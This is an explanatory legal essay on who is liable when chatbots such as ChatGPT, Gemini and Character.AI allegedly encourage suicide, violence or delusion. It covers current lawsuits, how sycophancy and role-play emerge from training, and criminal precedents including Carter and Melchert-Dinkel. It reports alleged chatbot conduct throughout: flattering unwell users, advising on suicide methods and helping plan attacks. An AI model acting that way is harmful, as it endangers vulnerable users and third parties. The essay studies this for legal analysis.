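# Legal responsibility when an AI system urges a person to cause harm

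## What has happened, and what kinds of responsibility does the law recognise?

Since 2024, people in the United States have sued the companies behind AI chatbots over deaths and injuries that they say conversations with the chatbots contributed to. Most of the suits concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others concern Google's Gemini and Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. All of them raise the question of who is legally responsible when a chatbot's words encourage harm: the user who acted, the company that develops or operates the chatbot (its maker), or someone else, such as an investor.

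Three situations recur in these cases. In the first, a chatbot may encourage the user's own suicide. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT advised their son on killing himself and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post. The mother of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14, had brought a similar suit over Character.AI the year before. In the second, a chatbot may encourage an attack on other people. In *Gavalas v. Google* (March 2026), a father alleges that Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). In the third, a chatbot may reinforce a delusion that ends in violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself,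 and his family say that ChatGPT had fed his delusions in the weeks before, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

These are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Nearly everything public about the conversations comes from the people suing, who choose which messages to quote. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, searched federal dockets and the websites of state attorneys general and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

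### How a chatbot comes to encourage harm

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, generated the messages in these cases, and no employee of OpenAI or Google wrote them. A model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far, including everything the user has typed, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which despairing or conspiratorial exchanges usually continue in the same tone, so it tends to continue them that way too.

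Makers then train the model further on human approval. Paid raters, or users who press a thumbs-up button, mark the replies they prefer, and the training makes similar replies more likely. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the training produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or unwell. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for this fault. It explained the next month that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 also concern GPT-4o. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

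Role-play can have the same effect. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character in a lasting relationship with the user. The text given to the model begins with a description of the character, and the model continues it as that character would speak. A devoted lover or a fellow conspirator seldom breaks off to recommend a doctor. Memory makes the effect last beyond a single conversation. The software stores facts from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones, so a belief the user tried out in March can be treated as established fact in June.

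As safeguards, makers train their models to refuse some requests and to offer crisis-line numbers, and many run separate programs that scan conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The people at greatest risk may well be those who have the longest conversations. One plausible reason the safeguards weaken is that hundreds of pages of intimacy or shared belief influence the model's next words more than safety training based mostly on brief examples.

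Some allegations go beyond mirroring and flattery. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his father's claims that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy began to express suicidal thoughts. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) stress that Mathias had no history of mental health problems. This matters because a court will find it harder to conclude that a chatbot caused a death if it only echoed existing despair.

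People also disagree about how far anyone at the companies chose this behaviour. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, blames design that maximises engagement through artificial intimacy and constant validation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that several states now suing OpenAI treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. The training process described above is equally consistent with a less deliberate explanation, that a company optimised for approval and got flattery as a by-product. The two explanations support quite different degrees of blame. In either case, the human decisions that a court can examine are mostly made before the conversation, when the company decides how to train the model, when to release it and which safeguards to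 add. Sometimes they are made afterwards, if staff noticed the conversation and had to decide what to do.

### Criminal and civil liability

A public prosecutor brings a criminal case on behalf of the state and must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison or, for a company, a fine. Prosecutors can charge the user of an AI system under ordinary criminal law, as English prosecutors did with Jaswant Singh Chail, whose companion chatbot had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen.

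In a civil case, the injured person sues, or their family or estate does if they died. The plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard that American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers the balance of probabilities. A defendant who loses pays damages to compensate for the loss, and sometimes punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Judges can also order a defendant to do something or to stop doing it. In one San Francisco case, a woman said her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account when it first learned of the situation.

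News reports can blur the line between civil and criminal cases. State attorneys general are public officials, but their suits against OpenAI are civil. Private plaintiffs sometimes plead crimes in civil suits. The November 2025 suits include claims of assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, and Tech Justice Law's suits of October 2026 allege manslaughter and deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide. If the plaintiffs won on those claims, they would receive damages, but the defendant would not be convicted of a crime. Lawyers plead these claims because showing that a defendant broke a criminal statute can help to prove that it fell below the standard of care.

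Most crimes require a prohibited act together with a guilty state of mind. Speaking or writing can be the act. Doing nothing counts only where the accused had a legal duty to act, as a parent has towards a child. Where the offence includes a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the act caused it. As for the state of mind, the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on since 1962, sets out four grades:

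- A person acts *purposely* if they aim at the result.
- They act *knowingly* if they are practically certain that it will follow.
- They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- They act *negligently* if they fail to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it. The failure has to be a gross one, which makes criminal negligence harder to prove than the civil kind.

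This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots. A language model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it, and in most of these conversations nobody at the company knew at the time what the model was writing. Any criminal case against a maker therefore has to rest on what people did, and their state of mind, at some time other than during the conversation.

Civil liability requires less than criminal liability. To succeed in a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove four elements. The first is that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm, or sometimes to protect, people in the plaintiff's position. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken. The third is that the breach caused the harm, and the fourth is that the plaintiff suffered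 damage of a kind that the law compensates.

Causation requires both that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the two are closely enough connected. The second test usually depends on whether someone in the defendant's place could have foreseen that sort of harm. A later event, such as another person's deliberate act, may be a superseding cause that breaks the legal link. These cases nearly always end with a deliberate act by the user, so makers focus their defence on duty and causation. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

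Wihbey, a commentator, told Northeastern Global News that causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs to prove. In March, a jury found Meta negligent for making its platforms addictive to children and teenagers. The same article contrasts the OpenAI suits with that case because the Meta case involved children. The contrast holds only in part, because Raine and Habib were also children.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the maker behaved unreasonably. The defect may lie in the design, in the manufacture of a particular item, or in a missing or inadequate warning. In practice, many states judge designs and warnings by tests that consider reasonableness, so strict liability differs less from negligence than the names suggest. Most American states recognise strict liability for products,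 which is why so much effort goes into arguing over whether a chatbot is one. If it is, an established body of law applies that some would call highly punitive, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service.

### What the early stages of a lawsuit prove

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claims fail even if every alleged fact is true. In California state courts, the equivalent is a demurrer. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact for a jury to resolve. Trial comes next,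 followed by any appeal. The parties can settle at any point, and often do.

A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has usually decided a question of law while assuming that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling gives the plaintiff access to the company's internal documents and a stronger position in settlement talks. But the judge has not found that the conversation went as alleged or that it caused any harm.

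*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Setzer's death, shows the difference. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let most of the others proceed to discovery. Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the case, correctly wrote that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" Google's assistance and knowledge. But it presented the court's jurisdiction over the app's two founders as settled when, by Moen's account of the order, the judge had left them free to renew their objection after discovery. The founders never had to do so, because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. In October the family dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that they cannot bring it again, and the allegations were never tested.

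In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit over Soelberg's death. OpenAI had objected that the family was already suing in California state court, on behalf of his mother's estate, over the same events. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge held the two cases did not overlap enough for the federal court to stand aside. The ruling did not depend on what ChatGPT had written to Soelberg, so it does not establish whether OpenAI could be liable for his death.

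### How many suits there are, and of what kind

In early November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed 13 product liability suits over chatbots, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. By 4 September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits alleging psychological harm, injury or death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

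One event accounts for much of that growth. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Victims and their families filed seven suits in April and 30 more in September, so the 50-odd suits stem from far fewer than 50 separate incidents. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account months earlier and failed to tell the police. OpenAI disputes their version of its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

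Many of the remaining suits are before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. A judge of the Superior Court of California (2026) granted a petition to coordinate them, which Raine's father and another plaintiff opposed, and they now form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the ChatGPT cases. Coordination puts cases that share legal and factual questions before one judge, while each keeps its own plaintiff and facts. The group began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had reached 33 by 1 December. Some of these also appear in Harrison Dupré's count, so the two figures cannot be added. According to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July to expect 50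 or more cases, and the litigation could last for years.

The coordinated plaintiffs mostly claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, but their injuries vary more widely. Some cases concern suicides, while other plaintiffs, such as Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived and say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a less typical suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication.

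Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. This may be easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, since a state suing over deceptive statements does not generally have to show that the chatbot caused any particular person's death. OpenAI answered that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court had ruled on any of the state suits by 25 October.

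The first cases, against Character.AI, have largely ended. Its maker, Character Technologies, settled *Garcia* and three other suits by families, and the plaintiffs dismissed all four with prejudice in October 2026. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on the 12th of that month.

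## When is it a crime for a person to urge someone to commit suicide?

The closest criminal precedents to the chatbot cases concern people who sent the messages themselves. Under the rules on aiding and abetting, someone who helps or encourages another person's crime with the required state of mind can be guilty of that crime. These rules do not cover encouraging suicide in England or most of the United States, because suicide is no longer a crime there. To convict, a prosecutor needs either a statute that makes the encouragement an offence in its own right, or an argument that the encourager caused the death and so committed a homicide. About 40 American states have statutes on assisting suicide. Massachusetts does not, and its prosecutors argued homicide in the best-known case of this kind.

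### Commonwealth v. Carter

Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy met in 2012. They lived in different Massachusetts towns and carried on their relationship mostly by text message and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times, but each time he had stopped or sought rescue. Carter at first urged him to get professional help. In June 2014, when she was about to enter hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too, but he refused. Justice Kafker (2019) writes in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* that the tenor of their conversations changed after that.

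Over the next weeks Carter helped Roy plan how, where and when he would die. The messages quoted in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (Justice Cordy, 2016) show her assuring him that his family would accept his death, complaining each time he put it off, and making him promise. Four times in the last two days she told him he just had to do it. She also threatened to get him treatment he did not want if he kept delaying. Two days before he died she told friends he was missing, although she was in touch with him. The prosecutor called this a dry run and argued that Carter wanted her friends' attention and did not want them to find out she had lied.

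Roy, who was 18, began the attempt on the evening of 12 July 2014. Phone records show two calls between him and Carter, then 17, each lasting more than forty minutes, in the period when police believe the attempt was under way. Nobody recorded the calls. The only account of the crucial moment comes from Carter, who texted a friend two months later that Roy had become scared and stopped, and that she had told him to go back.

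Carter gave up her right to a jury, so Judge Lawrence Moniz tried the case alone. He convicted her of involuntary manslaughter on 16 June 2017. He found that her conduct between 30 June and 12 July, including her text messages, was wanton and reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved that it caused Roy's death. Roy had done his own research, obtained what he needed, chosen the place and begun the attempt. Moniz described this as a "chain of self-causation", which Roy broke when he stopped. Stopping was consistent with his behavior after earlier attempts, when he had told a parent or called a friend. Carter then instructed him to resume, although she knew his doubts and fears, and Moniz held that this instruction caused his death. The judge considered it irrelevant that Roy might have tried again on another day.

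Moniz also held Carter responsible for what she failed to do next. Under a Massachusetts precedent, *Commonwealth v. Levesque*, a person whose actions put someone's life at risk must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and Carter had taken on that duty by sending Roy back. She knew where he was, about half a mile from the town's police and fire departments, and had obtained his mother's and sister's phone numbers a few days earlier. She did not call anyone or tell Roy to stop.

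Phillips's *Sticks and Stones May Break Your Bones, but Words Can Also Kill* gives Carter's sentence as two and a half years. She had to serve 15 months of it and went to jail in February 2019, according to CBS News' *U.S. Supreme Court Declines To Hear Appeal Of Michelle Carter Texting Suicide*. The US Supreme Court refused to hear her case on 13 January 2020, as SCOTUSblog's *Carter v. Massachusetts* records, ten days before her scheduled release. The refusal was not a ruling that the state court was right, and it left the decision binding in Massachusetts and only persuasive elsewhere.

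### How words can amount to manslaughter

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, considered in 2016 whether a grand jury had heard enough evidence to charge Carter, and in 2019 whether the trial evidence supported her conviction. Massachusetts judges have defined involuntary manslaughter case by case, and the statute sets only the punishment. The prosecutor must prove that the accused acted intentionally, that the conduct was wanton or reckless, and that it caused the death. To show intent, the prosecutor had to prove that Carter meant to say what she said, but not that she meant Roy to die.

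In Massachusetts, conduct is wanton or reckless if it creates a high likelihood of substantial harm to another person. A prosecutor can show either that the accused knew of the grave danger and went ahead anyway, or that an ordinary person who knew what the accused knew would have recognised the danger. The second option makes the standard wider than recklessness under the Model Penal Code, which requires the accused to have been aware of the risk.

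Kafker thought this element was clearly met. Carter's lawyers wanted the court to ask what an ordinary juvenile would have realised, but Kafker saw no need to decide whether that was the right test, because Moniz had convicted her on her own knowledge of the danger. Massachusetts law does not require such knowledge for a conviction.

Causation was much harder. Carter argued that she was miles away and that going back was Roy's own decision. Cordy answered that words can overcome a person's will to live, and that when they do, the victim's act is not independent of the speaker. He relied on the relationship, the constant pressure, Roy's fragile state, and what he called Carter's virtual presence by phone. He also drew on two older cases. In *Persampieri* (1961), a husband taunted his wife after she threatened suicide, handed her a loaded gun and told her how to fire it. In *Atencio* (1963),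 the court upheld the manslaughter convictions of two men who played Russian roulette with a third, who died. In both cases the accused was in the room and a weapon changed hands. Cordy acknowledged that the court had never considered a manslaughter charge based on words alone.

A weak point in the 2019 opinion is that when Moniz, the trial judge, explained his verdict, he did not expressly find that Carter had coerced Roy. Kafker answered that Moniz's finding on causation included coercion, in the sense of overpowering Roy's will, and that appeal courts presume trial judges know the law. But it would have been better for Moniz to make the finding expressly, because coercion is what separates Carter's crime from encouragement, and Kafker himself insisted that she "did not merely encourage" Roy.

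The evidence that Carter gave the instruction is also thin. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Marx, Fick and colleagues, 2019), her lawyers' request that the US Supreme Court hear her case, objects that the instruction appears only in a rambling text by Carter, whom the prosecutors themselves had portrayed as an attention-seeking liar. Kafker found corroboration in the earlier messages, the phone contact and photographs of the scene that matched her description. This satisfies the Massachusetts rule, which requires only some evidence that the crime was real, but none of it independently shows that she told Roy to go back.

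### Was the law too vague, and was the speech protected?

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. The court thought its older cases, going back to *Bowen* (1816), gave fair warning. In *Bowen*, a judge told a jury that urging a fellow prisoner to kill himself could be homicide, though the jury acquitted. Cordy added that Carter plainly suspected she was breaking the law, because she had asked Roy to delete their messages, lied to the police, and told a friend she could go to jail.

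Marx and colleagues replied that a criminal law must not only give fair warning but also give prosecutors and judges clear enough guidelines to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Cordy and Kafker both wrote that the case was not about people who comfort, or even help, a mature adult facing a terminal illness. In the petition, Marx and colleagues ask how old and how ill the person must be, and who decides. They argue that under the court's approach, a woman who physically helps her dying husband kill himself might never face charges, while someone who only talks could go to prison.

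This objection has merit. After a death, a prosecutor could say that almost any successful persuasion overpowered the victim's will, and neither opinion contains a test for whether it did. Carter's case is easier than most because Roy had stopped his suicide attempt and she knew it.

On free speech, Kafker reasoned that manslaughter law regulates conduct and does not mention speech, and that Carter's words were "speech integral to criminal conduct", which the First Amendment does not protect. He added that the conviction would survive even strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction on speech to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn. He wrote that the restriction covered only pressure that overpowers a person's will to live, not general discussion of suicide.

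In their petition, Carter's lawyers challenge the first step. The exception for integral speech comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), which upheld an injunction against union picketing. In that case, the speech accompanied other unlawful activity. Her lawyers argue that because Carter only spoke, there was no separate conduct for her speech to be integral to, and the court had simply relabelled speech as "verbal conduct". They also quote the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh, who complains that the exception "lacks content" and can justify restrictions on many kinds of disfavoured speech.

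Phillips takes a middle position. She thinks Moniz was right to convict, but would limit convictions for manslaughter by words alo​ne to cases much like Carter's. She would require prosecutors to prove purpose, knowledge and intent, a much higher standard than wanton or reckless conduct. She would prefer the Massachusetts legislature to write a statute on assisted suicide. The case prompted proposals there to criminalise suicide coercion, the AP reported in January 2020.

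### Months of abuse: Commonwealth v. Inyoung You

Moniz found on the evidence that weeks of pressure had not caused Roy's death. Boston prosecutors tested the same point in their case against Inyoung You, whose boyfriend, Alexander Urtula, killed himself on 20 May 2019, the day he was due to graduate from Boston College. The Suffolk County District Attorney's *Young Woman Pleads Guilty to Manslaughter for her Role in Boyfriend's Suicide* (2021) describes an 18-month relationship of worsening verbal, physical and psychological abuse. In the last seven and a half weeks, the couple exchanged 75,337 text messages. Inyoung You sent 47,130 of them, roughly 900 a day, and repeatedly told Urtula to kill himself. She tracked his phone that morning and was present when he died.

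The prosecutors described no final command like Carter's. But they said that Urtula became suicidal only because of the abuse, citing his medical records, his journal and the testimony of family and friends. Roy, by contrast, had been suicidal for years before Carter began to encourage him.

In January 2021 Judge Christine Roach refused to dismiss the charge of manslaughter by commission, meaning by what the accused did. She found that the defendant's words could have caused Urtula to take his life, according to Boston 25 News' *Woman charged in suicide death of Boston College student pleads guilty*. Inyoung You pleaded guilty that December and received a suspended sentence of two and a half years, with ten years' probation. Because of the plea, no trial tested whether her words caused his death, and no appeal court ruled on the question. The case therefore shows that Massachusetts prosecutors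 are willing to bring this charge, but it offers little evidence that they could prove it.

### Encouraging and assisting: State v. Melchert-Dinkel

Posing as a suicidal young nurse, William Melchert-Dinkel answered posts on suicide websites by two strangers, 32-year-old Mark Drybrough in England and 19-year-old Nadia Kajouji in Canada. He pretended to care about them, claimed that he would die too, and urged each of them to use a particular method. Both killed themselves. A Minnesota statute made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, and a trial judge found that Melchert-Dinkel had advised and encouraged both suicides.

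The state's Supreme Court reversed the convictions in March 2014, in an opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*. The state had argued that his speech was unprotected because it was integral to criminal conduct. The court rejected this argument, and a similar one based on incitement, because suicide is not a crime. The state argued in the alternative that his words were integral to the crime of assisting suicide. The court rejected that argument as circular because the statute did not require physical assistance, so the state was in effect claiming that the speech was unprotected because the statute prohibited it.

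The court then applied strict scrutiny to each verb. To "assist" someone is to provide what they need to commit suicide, which can be done through speech, such as by giving a particular person instructions about methods. The court upheld the ban on assisting because it covered only speech that was this directly linked to a death. It struck out "advise" and "encourage" because they can mean merely offering someone support or expressing an opinion about suicide to them.

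Justice Page agreed about those two words but thought that "assist" required a concrete act. He warned that the majority's reading might criminalise books that describe suicide methods. The majority answered that the statute covered only speech aimed at an individual. *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (Dorf on Law, 2014) concluded that the majority was wrong and questioned its decision to strike down part of the statute. *Minnesota Supreme Court Reverses Conviction for Assisting Suicide Online* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2014) criticised the ruling from the opposite direction, asking by what standard a court could decide that speech had really assisted anyone.

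The trial judge reconsidered the same evidence and convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. On appeal, Judge Smith (2015), in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*, held that the prosecution had to prove a direct causal link between the words and the suicide, but not that death was imminent when Melchert-Dinkel wrote them. Melchert-Dinkel objected that Drybrough had already made up his mind, had also received instructions from someone else, and had died four days after their last contact. Smith still upheld the conviction over Drybrough. According to Courthouse News, he thought the timing supported a causal link because Drybrough died less than a month after the first message. He overturned the conviction over Kajouji because she had kept to her own plan and Melchert-Dinkel had only encouraged, advised and comforted her.

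Marx and colleagues go too far in saying that a Minnesota court would have thrown out Carter's conviction. Minnesota's statute singled out speech about suicide, whereas Massachusetts charged Carter under a general law against causing death. Her conduct might well have counted as assisting suicide in Minnesota, since by Cordy's account she helped Roy choose the method he used. The two courts do disagree about whether speech can be integral to a crime that consists only of speech, and the US Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

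### Statutes on encouraging suicide and self-harm

Minnesota Statutes' *609.215 Suicide* (2025) still prints all three verbs, with a note that the court removed "advises" and "encourages" from the first subdivision. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $30,000 fine. Both verbs also remain in the second subdivision, which covers attempted suicide. The note does not mention them there, though the court's reasoning seems to apply equally. The section also lets close relatives ask a judge to restrain someone who is about to break the law, and sue for compensatory and punitive damages afterwards.

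Elsewhere in the United States, words alone are often not enough for a conviction. Marx and colleagues cite Rhode Island, where a person is guilty only if they intend to assist a suicide and either supply the physical means or take part in a physical act, neither of which Carter did.

English law is much broader. The *Suicide Act 1961* replaced the crime of suicide with a separate offence. Under section 2, a person is guilty if they do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide and intend it to have that effect. The offence doesn't require anyone to die or attempt suicide. The accused doesn't need to have a particular person in mind either, so a general post on a website can qualify, which is what the Minnesota court wanted to exclude. Someone who arranges for another person to do the encouraging is treated as having done it themselves.

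The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010) notes that no prosecution can proceed without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the service. This lets the Director screen prosecutions for a very wide offence. Carter's text messages, which Moniz could not connect to Roy's death, could have been enough for a conviction in England even if Roy had lived. But an English prosecutor using this section would have to prove that she intended to encourage him, not just that she was reckless.

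The Online Safety Act 2023 extended the same approach to injury short of death. Section 184 makes it an offence to communicate something capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, intending to encourage or assist it. Serious self-harm means self-harm that amounts to grievous bodily harm, the English legal term for really serious injury. Again, a person can commit the offence even if no one is hurt. The maximum sentence is five years.

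### The same words from a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot had sent Roy everything that Carter sent, and had told him to go back when he stopped. The pressure would still exist, and it would be easier to prove without a confession because the transcript would include the final instruction. Roy would be just as vulnerable. If the software had a memory, its replies might draw on his earlier attempts and his fears about his family. It would also be available throughout and answer within seconds. If a phone call from another town made Carter virtually present, it is hard to see why an exchange with a chatbot during the attempt would be less immediate.

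Whether it would overpower his will is less certain. Kafker stressed that Carter was Roy's girlfriend and his closest, perhaps only, confidant in planning his suicide. A companion chatbot can come to hold that place in a user's life. But Carter badgered someone who had changed his mind, and a sycophantic model is more likely to go along with whatever the user wants at that moment, which may include stopping. The advice that Adam Raine's parents allege would look more like assisting, as Minnesota defines it, than like the coercion in *Carter*. (Whether a user's own decision to die defeats a civil claim is a separate matter.)

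The comparison fails on the elements that concern the accused's own conduct and knowledge. Carter chose her words, knew Roy's history and knew that the attempt was under way. When a chatbot writes the messages, no person is in that position. The wider Massachusetts test does not fill the gap, because it depends on what a reasonable person with the accused's knowledge would have realised, and an engineer who never saw the conversation would have known nothing about Roy. The engineer might have known months earlier that the model sometimes encouraged suicidal users, but a charge based on awareness of that general risk would be about how the company built and sold its product. An organisation can at least be a defendant. A Minnesota court upheld the conviction of Final Exit Network, a right-to-die group, for assisting a suicide, according to MPR News' *Minnesota assisted-suicide conviction upheld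 for Final Exit* (2016).

Carter's failure to get help is also a difficult basis for liability when the urging comes from a chatbot. A chatbot could have told Roy to stop as easily as she could, and it could have alerted someone if its maker had connected it to a way of doing so. But the duty to act falls on a person who has created the danger, and the law imposes no duties on software. If the company's monitoring flagged the conversation and an employee read it while Roy was still alive, that employee would know of the danger and could call for help. A prosecutor would still have to show that the employee or the company had put Roy in danger, as Carter did, and so had a duty to help him.

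In England the crime requires intent. The law does not treat software as having intent, and the people who built it would rarely have it. The rule about arranging for someone else to do the encouraging applies only where that someone is a "person", so it would not cover a chatbot. A human who deliberately set up a chatbot to push its users towards suicide would probably still be guilty, even without knowing who would use it, because setting it up would itself be an act capable of encouraging suicide.

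## Could a chatbot's maker be prosecuted for a user's crime?

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and attempted murder, and plan to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. His trial has been delayed until 8 June 2027, and his lawyers still have to address questions about his mental state, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

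Prosecutors also read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, and on 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Ramsden and Loring (2026), two lawyers who analysed it, call it one of the first public attempts by an American state to explore whether an AI developer is criminally liable for a user's violence. Uthmeier says ChatGPT advised Ikner on weapons, timing and where to find the most people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, adds that in the last hours before the shooting Ikner asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

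OpenAI denies responsibility. In *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, Schneider (2026) reports that a company spokeswoman said ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public internet sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI also says that after the shooting it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police.

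The investigation was still open in September 2026, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), which mentions no charges against OpenAI or its staff. By then, Uthmeier had widened the investigation to cover the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the suspect had allegedly also asked ChatGPT questions. He had also filed a civil suit against OpenAI, and victims' families have filed their own.

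### Would a person in ChatGPT's place face a murder charge?

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He was relying on Florida's law of principals, under which anyone who aids, abets, counsels, hires or otherwise procures a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out, provided the crime is at least attempted. The helper doesn't have to be present.

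The announcement summarises this rule but leaves out the required state of mind. Florida's standard jury instructions allow jurors to convict a helper only if he had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done". He must also have said or done something that was meant to, and did, incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise the crime. For premeditated murder, he must have intended a killing.

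A librarian who answered Ikner's questions one at a time, without seeing how they were connected, would have committed no crime. A friend who knew the plan and wanted it to succeed would be guilty of murder, even if every fact he supplied was in a public library. It is harder to judge someone who guesses the plan but keeps answering because he is obliging or doesn't care, and a sycophantic chatbot behaves most like this person.

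A California case from 1967, *People v. Lauria*, concerned someone in roughly that position. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The appeal court held that this knowledge did not make him a co-conspirator, because he had no special stake in their business and did nothing to promote it. But the court suggested that a supplier's definite knowledge of a serious felony might be enough to infer that he intended to help. A Florida jury could draw the same inference about a person who plainly understood that he was helping to plan a mass shooting.

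Uthmeier's comparison holds only if the conversations made the plan clear before ChatGPT gave the useful answers. The questions Perry describes would alarm most people if they came close together, but much less if scattered among months of homework questions. The public does not have enough of the record to tell. The prosecutors in Ikner's own trial have been more cautious than Uthmeier about discussing the chats, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

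In September Uthmeier said that the questions should at least have raised a red flag and led to a call to the police. That is an accusation of carelessness, which is not enough to make someone an accomplice to murder.

OpenAI's answer is incomplete too. Florida's statute covers aid as well as encouragement, so a helper can be guilty without urging anyone on. This is true even if the information was public, as long as the helper knew what it was for and intended the result. OpenAI's better argument is that nobody at the company knew what the information was for.

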